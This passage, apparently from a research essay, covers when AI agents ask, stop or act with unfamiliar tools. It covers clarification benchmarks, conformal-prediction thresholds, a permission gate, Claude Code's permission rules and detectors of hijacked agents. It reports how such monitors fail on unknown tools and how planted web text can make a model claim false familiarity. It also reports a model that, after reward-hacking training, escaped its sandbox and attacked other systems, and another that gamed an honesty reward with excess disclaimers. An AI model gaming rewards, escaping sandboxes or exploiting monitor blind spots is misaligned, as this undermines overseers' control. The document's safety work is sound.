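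Agents had to explore to find most of the gaps. On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. A declaration made only at the start would therefore miss many gaps, so agents should also be able to make or revise one as they learn more.

The researchers scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

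precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent cannot get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its precision and Ask-F1 would both have been 80%.

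The next table compares success when the task included all the missing facts with success when the agent had to decide whether to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task type and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
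| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

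Newer models did better on the software tasks. When they had to ask, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%. On the database questions, GPT-5.5 solved 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions, many of them too broad to count as relevant. Limiting the number of questions would make Gemini less tiresome but would not help GPT-5.3-Codex, which already asked too few.

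The drop in success makes the models' judgment look somewhat worse than it was. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and a solution passed only if the agent resolved every gap. If an agent resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.61, independently, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. It then has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual result on the database questions. The risk of failure can compound in the same way when a task with an unfamiliar tool depends on several things the agent does not know.

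Trinh and colleagues improved the questions Qwen3 32B asked by training it with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on tasks held out from training. A model trained only on database questions also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

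Rewarding unchecked diagnoses had the opposite effect in the AGNI experiment, probably because HiL-Bench had a list of the real gaps to check each question against. A developer who wants to train agents to declare unfamiliar tools could build such a list from the tests with and without documentation.

The size of the rewards also determines how readily an agent asks. Leaving aside the final reward, a question with probability *p* of being relevant earns 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 25%. If interruptions are especially disruptive, a developer can raise the penalty for irrelevant questions. With a penalty of 0.3, an agent would gain on average only from questions that are more likely than not to be relevant.

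### From missing information to unfamiliar tools

None of these benchmarks directly measures unfamiliarity. AgentAbstain and HiL-Bench mostly test whether agents notice missing information, conflicting instructions or evidence, and broken or absent tools. The scenarios for quitting mostly involve vague requests. An agent could handle all of these cases perfectly and still delete the wrong data because it misunderstands what a familiar-looking command removes.

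The results are still relevant to unfamiliar tools, because there too the agent must hold back after noticing a problem. Agents often failed to hold back even when the problem was plainly visible, and there is no obvious reason for them to do better when the problem is their own ignorance of a tool.

Noticing a problem is probably harder with unfamiliar tools than these scores suggest. In AgentAbstain, models did best when the available tools could not do the job, which an agent can discover by reading the tool list. They did worst when they had to compare two conflicting sources of evidence. To notice that its belief about a tool is outdated, an agent has to compare the documentation with that belief, which it has never written down.

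An agent can often learn how a tool behaves from documentation or a harmless trial, whereas only a person could supply the answers in HiL-Bench. In that respect, unfamiliar tools should be easier to deal with. But these benchmarks measure little of an agent's ability to choose the right source, because AgentAbstain accepts a refusal and a question as equally correct, and asking is the only way to fill a gap in HiL-Bench.

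A direct test could extend SURE-Act's 24 pairs to sets of five. The five cases in each set would share a task and an in-house function, and would differ only in where the agent can find one fact about that function.

| Where the fact is | Correct response |
|---|---|
| In the tool definition the agent already has | Act |
| In the documentation | Look up, then act |
| Nowhere in writing, but a disposable copy would reveal it | Test, then act |
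| Known only to the system's owner | Ask, then act |
| Not available before the deadline | Stop, and report what is missing |

The researcher would score the first response as well as the final result, because an agent might guess correctly. The researcher would also exclude functions that the model already knows, so that the test measures how it responds to unfamiliar ones. The version in which the agent should simply act would show which agents look things up or ask too much.

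### Asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical rule to decide when a robot should ask for help. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score, and the robot discards those below a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

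The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases with known answers to decide which options are plausible in a new one. The developer collects *N* such calibration cases and records how much confidence the model gave the correct option in each. For an acceptable failure rate ε, the threshold is the *k*th highest of these scores, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

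Suppose ε is 0.2, and in nine calibration cases the model gave the correct option scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Then *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-highest score is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

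If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the method guarantees that the correct option will be on the list at least 80% of the time, even if the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated. The robot will then also succeed at least 80% of the time, provided that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases in their experiments, and their method required 10% to 24% less human help than other methods.

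A robot or agent usually takes many steps, and each depends on earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that this limits how well accurate confidence at each step predicts whether a whole run will succeed. KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence that the correct option receives at any step.

Later work has reduced the number of questions robots ask. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained the model so that wrong options fall below the threshold more often. With a target of 95%, the simulated robot needed help in 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In 80 scenarios with new objects, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants, the correct plan stayed above the threshold 98.1% of the time without recalibration. This is encouraging, but the robot was doing the same four kinds of task,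 and the guarantee did not cover the new objects.

A larger change can break the method. An agent with outdated experience of the calendar in *Experience Rot* might assign 0.97 confidence to the old field name, `attendees`, and 0.02 to the new one, `guests`. With a threshold of 0.30, only the wrong option remains, so the rule detects no doubt between options and the agent acts without asking. Coverage can also fall when inputs mislead the model in other ways. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage dropped from 90% to 74% when other models in a discussion unanimously supported a wrong answer.

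The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when this problem exists. If 5% of an agent's calls involve unfamiliar tools, the agent can get every one of those wrong and still meet a 95% target. A developer should therefore calibrate separately on tools known to be unfamiliar to the model. With ε at 0.05, this takes at least 19 calibration cases, and many more for a reliable threshold. With fewer than 19, the formula keeps every option on the list, so the agent always asks.

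Separate calibration works only for new tools that resemble those in the calibration set. When a tool's definition has just changed, the developer has no calibration cases for it yet, so the harness should send the agent to the current documentation, however confident the agent is.

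## Tying permissions to unfamiliarity

Agents often carry on when they should look something up or ask a question. A gate is a rule in the harness that blocks or limits actions until a condition is met, so it does not rely on the agent to stop itself. For an unfamiliar tool, the condition is evidence of how the tool behaves.

### How the gate works

Suppose a finance team's agent has to clear last year's paid invoices with an in-house command, `archive_invoices`. The harness keeps a record for each combination of model version, operation and installation. It puts the command behind the gate if the agent declares the command unfamiliar, if the record shows no earlier use, or if the fingerprint of the command's definition has changed since the last successful use.

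First use is a crude trigger, because a model may know a public command thoroughly before running it in a particular deployment. But it works without the agent's cooperation, and it happens only once per operation, so an agent with 40 functions will set it off at most 40 times until something changes. An agent can declare unfamiliarity at any point, such as when it needs an option it has never used after fifty successful calls.

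Behind the gate, the agent regains its permissions in steps.

| Step | What the agent may do | What the harness requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open documentation and run queries that change nothing | Nothing |
| Trial | Change disposable data | A passage or query result for each unknown property, or a record that the agent searched and found none |
| Reversible | Change small amounts of real data | A trial whose result matched the agent's written prediction, and a tested way to undo the change |
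| Irreversible | Take one named action | Evidence about the exact target, and approval from a person or from a rule that a person wrote |

The documentation for `archive_invoices` says that the command archives invoices up to a given date, but not whether that date is included. The agent predicts that `until=2025-12-31` will not archive an invoice dated 31 December. It creates two invoices in a test ledger, runs the command and finds that both are gone from the active list. Because the prediction was wrong, the harness keeps the agent at the trial step until a new prediction proves correct. The agent then checks that `restore_invoices` brings back an archived invoice, and archives one month of real invoices. Permanently deleting the archive has a separate gate.

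An agent should get permission only for the actions its evidence covers. The trial shows how the command treats dates, but not whether the company's tax report leaves out archived invoices.

A run of successful calls is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If calls fail independently, an operation that fails 9.5% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 successful calls in a row. A good record can therefore justify allowing more calls that are reversible, but an irreversible action needs its own evidence.

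### Why a claim of familiarity should not lift the gate

A declaration of unfamiliarity may reduce an agent's permissions, but a claim of familiarity should not extend them. Mistaken claims of familiarity can wrongly allow a deletion, while an unneeded declaration usually leads to an unnecessary look-up.

An agent's claims of familiarity are more likely to be false at the gate than across all its actions, because the harness has already picked out doubtful cases. This weakens the objection that ignoring these claims wastes information because most of them are true. Suppose an agent declares unfamiliarity with 80% of the tools it does not know and 10% of those it does. If one action in ten involves an unfamiliar tool, the agent will claim familiarity in 830 of 1,000 actions, and 20 of those claims (2.4%) will be false. If half of all first uses involve unfamiliar tools, the agent will claim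 familiarity in 55 of 100 first uses at the gate, and 10 of those claims (18%) will be false.

Agents also tend to overestimate themselves, and an attacker can plant text in a web page that leads a model to claim knowledge it lacks. If only evidence can lift the restriction, such a claim has no effect. This requirement barely slows an agent that really knows the tool, since it can quickly find the relevant passage and make a correct prediction.

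Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already ties some permissions to unfamiliarity. According to Anthropic, when a user copies a project from elsewhere, the software ignores MCP server approvals in the project's shared settings until the user trusts the folder. Rejections take effect from any settings file. Similarly, if a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the agent can't lift that restriction by deciding for itself that the review has happened.

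### The precedent of automated driving

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars with automated lane keeping. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The system must detect when it meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, roadworks or bad weather, and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can include stopping.

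The car's permissions depend on what it can demonstrate. It has to check its sensors continuously, for instance by confirming after each start that it has detected an object at or beyond the range its manufacturer declared. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the sensors detect no vehicle approaching in the next lane, the car must still assume that one is approaching at the edge of their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

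The comparison is imperfect because engineers can list many of the conditions in which a lane-keeping system fails, but nobody has a complete list of the gaps in a model's knowledge of its tools. However, an agent can usually wait without doing any harm, while a car has to keep moving as it waits for the driver.

### How deployed agents treat new tools, folders and servers

A server can describe its tools' behaviour to the harness through annotations. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may be destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The cautious default is to assume that a tool without annotations can make changes, possibly destructive ones. Many servers omit the hints, though, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

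The hints are not guarantees, since a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. The protocol requires harnesses to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the protocol's design, argued for ignoring hints from untrusted servers entirely. The asymmetric rule suggests a compromise in which a harness can add a confirmation because of an untrusted server's warning, but should not remove one because of its reassurance. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the hints when deciding on approvals but relies on a sandbox for security.

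Claude Code has several rules about new things. Its permission modes determine which actions it can take without asking. In Manual mode, the user approves most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier reviews many of these actions instead. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The table draws on Anthropic's current documentation on permission modes and security.

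| What is new | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| A folder | Asks the user whether to trust it when an interactive session starts |
| An MCP server listed in a project's files | Leaves it unconnected until the user approves it |
| A file outside the working folders, in auto mode | Asks at the first read, and can block all such reads from then on |
| Infrastructure that the user has not listed as trusted | Treats it as external |
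| A command that no rule covers | Asks the user in Manual mode; usually sends it to the classifier in auto mode |
| A database or other stateful resource that the agent did not create in the session | By default, blocks its deletion in auto mode unless the user named it |

The last rule would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but Crane was using Cursor. Another rule comes close to a gate that evidence can lift. The classifier blocks a command to force-delete a folder if it gives the path only as a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation. The agent can clear the block by rerunning the command with the exact path written out. Claude Code also gathers some evidence itself, checking for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and giving the classifier the result.

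A gate for unfamiliar tools would need more evidence than Claude Code's own requests give the classifier. These requests leave out tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. As a result, the classifier doesn't see the documentation the agent has read. A developer can pass on selected evidence through a hook, a small program that runs after a tool call.

Snowflake is stricter about new folders in CoCo Desktop, its coding agent. If a folder is untrusted, the editor view blocks chat with the agent and disables the project's servers, but the user can still edit files and run commands by hand.

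These systems mostly base permissions on trust, location and danger, and none of the rules above depends on whether the model knows how a tool behaves. A user may completely trust a colleague's server even though the model has never encountered its tools, and approving the server doesn't teach the model how they behave. A server can also change its tools while connected. Claude Code accepts notices of these changes without making the user disconnect, and a harness could use the same notices to restore permission checks on the changed tools.

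### When Claude Code stops to ask

Agents sometimes pause on their own in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

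The pattern varies with the complexity of the task, not with the novelty of the tools. A simple task with an unfamiliar command would count as low complexity, but a declaration rule most needs to cover that case. The reasons for stopping do not cover it either.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
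| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Unfamiliarity with a tool is not among these common reasons, though some cases may fall under the broader categories. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions may have filled gaps that the agent should have declared. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into categories, so the shares are approximate. The data also predate auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

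### Monitors that do not know the tools

A developer might hope a monitor will catch whatever the agent fails to declare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested monitors that detect a different problem, agents following instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The monitors read the record of a finished session and score how likely it is that someone hijacked the agent. To imitate new tools, the researchers hid a growing share of tool names from monitors that had learned those names in training.

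| Monitor | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Simple classifier using tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Simple classifier using behaviour alone | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The neural network was the best of the three when every tool was known and the worst when none were. The ranking had already begun to change when about half the calls involved unknown tools. The symbol for an unknown tool never appeared in the network's training data, so its response to that symbol was essentially arbitrary. Randomly hiding 20% of tool names during training largely fixed the false alarms, keeping their rate between 5% and 7%, and raised the AUROC with no known tools to 0.794.

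If attackers hijacked 20 of 1,000 sessions, the original network would raise about 44 false alarms on the other 980 when the tools were familiar, and about 722 when every tool was unfamiliar. A company that installs a new set of tools could lose the use of its monitor just when its agent is most likely to make mistakes.

A language model used as a monitor did better, probably because it can interpret a tool name it didn't see in training. When the researchers held out a whole field, such as email or banking, and all its tools, the language model scored 0.829 to 0.925 and the neural network 0.639 to 0.736. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 7% of the language model's alerts on the main test set would be correct. These results are a reason not to lift a gate just because a monitor has raised no alarm, though the tests used attacks on mostly synthetic records and so don't show how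 well a monitor detects honest mistakes with new tools.

### What the gate costs

A hypothetical example shows when the pauses are worthwhile. An agent takes 1,000 actions, 100 of them with unfamiliar tools. It declares unfamiliarity for 80% of those 100 actions and wrongly does so for 10% of the other 900. Actions with unfamiliar tools fail 20% of the time, and actions with familiar tools fail 1% of the time. The agent pauses for a check after each declaration, which prevents three quarters of the failures that would otherwise occur in those actions.

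Without the gate, there are 100 × 0.20 + 900 × 0.01 = 29 failures. The gate pauses 80 + 90 = 170 actions, which would otherwise have produced 80 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.01 = 16.9 failures. Checking them prevents about 12.7 of those failures, or one for every 13.4 pauses, and leaves 16.3 in total. Checking all 1,000 actions would prevent 21.75 failures, or one for every 46 checks.

That average of 46 makes checking everything look better than it is. Going from the gate to checking everything adds 830 checks and prevents only 9.1 more failures, or about 91 checks per additional failure prevented. That many checks could be reasonable for deletions of customer data, but hardly for draft emails.

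In general, let *u* be the share of actions with unfamiliar tools, *r* the recall, *f* the false alarm rate, *q* and *k* the failure rates with unfamiliar and familiar tools, and *c* the share of failures a check removes. Then

pauses per failure avoided = [*ur* + (1 − *u*)*f*] / (*c* × [*urq* + (1 − *u*)*fk*])

If *r* equals *f*, the declarations carry no information, and the result is the same as for checking actions at random.

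With everything else unchanged, lower recall makes the gate both less protective and less efficient.

| Recall | Pauses | Failures left | Pauses per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| 40% | 130 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| 80% | 170 | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| 95% | 185 | 14.1 | 12.4 |

The share of unfamiliar tools matters even more. The next table keeps recall at 80%.

| Actions with unfamiliar tools | Failures without the gate | Failures with it | Pauses per failure avoided | The same when checking everything |
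|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.9 | 10.0 | 55 | 112 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 12.8 | 20 | 68 |
| 10% | 29.0 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 46 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 30.5 | 8.5 | 20 |

At 1%, 99 of the 107 pauses are false alarms. A gate that responds only when a tool is used for the first time or its definition changes would be better for an agent that uses the same few tools every day. Declarations are more useful for an agent that moves between customers' systems.

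The calculation assumes that declared and undeclared cases are equally risky, which probably overstates the gate's benefit. An agent is likely to stay silent when it is confident in a false belief, and acting on that belief makes failure more likely. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar actions still produce 20 failures, but half of them occur in the 20 cases the agent does not declare. The gate then prevents only 8.2 failures, with 20.8 pauses for each failure prevented. A developer should therefore measure both how many unfamiliar cases the agent declares and how often undeclared actions fail.

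### Objections to the gate

A company should check every irreversible action, whether or not the agent declares unfamiliarity. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of roughly a million tool calls made through its public interface appeared irreversible, so this would take about eight pauses per 1,000 calls. These checks reduce the need for declarations but don't make them redundant, because the danger of an unfamiliar command may not be obvious, as with `prisma migrate diff`. The cautious defaults for MCP tools help, but commands that the agent types into a terminal have no such labels. Reversible mistakes also add up. If an agent books 200 meetings an hour late, someone has to find and correct them all.

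A gate could also interrupt people so often that they approve everything without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that some developers turn off permission checks altogether. In the autonomy data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many were evidently still watching. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

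In the invented case, if tired reviewers catch only a quarter of failures instead of three quarters, the gate pauses the agent 40 times for each failure it prevents. Most pauses should therefore not reach a person. If documentation and trials resolve nine out of ten pauses, only 17 of the 170 reach a reviewer, and the agent can send each one with a specific question and the evidence it has gathered. The harness also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. For example, when a Claude Code command in auto mode would delete a critical folder, the terminal shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown, then refuses the command if there is no reply.

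The hardest objection is that training can teach an agent to stay silent if it rewards only finished tasks. The asymmetric rule adds to this incentive, because declaring unfamiliarity can only reduce the agent's permissions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how badly a model can behave after training with flawed rewards. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks.

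Rewarding declarations directly can fail too. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. An agent rewarded for every declaration could similarly declare everything unfamiliar. As with rewarding questions, the remedy is to check each declaration against a list of real gaps.

The gate can also reduce what an agent gains by not declaring unfamiliarity, because first uses and changed definitions trigger it whatever the agent says. When the agent does declare a tool unfamiliar, it should first be sent to look the tool up, so that it can then continue. To check whether the agent has learned to keep quiet, the developer can occasionally turn off the other triggers in a sandbox, give the agent a harmless tool it cannot know, and record whether it declares the tool unfamiliar before using it.
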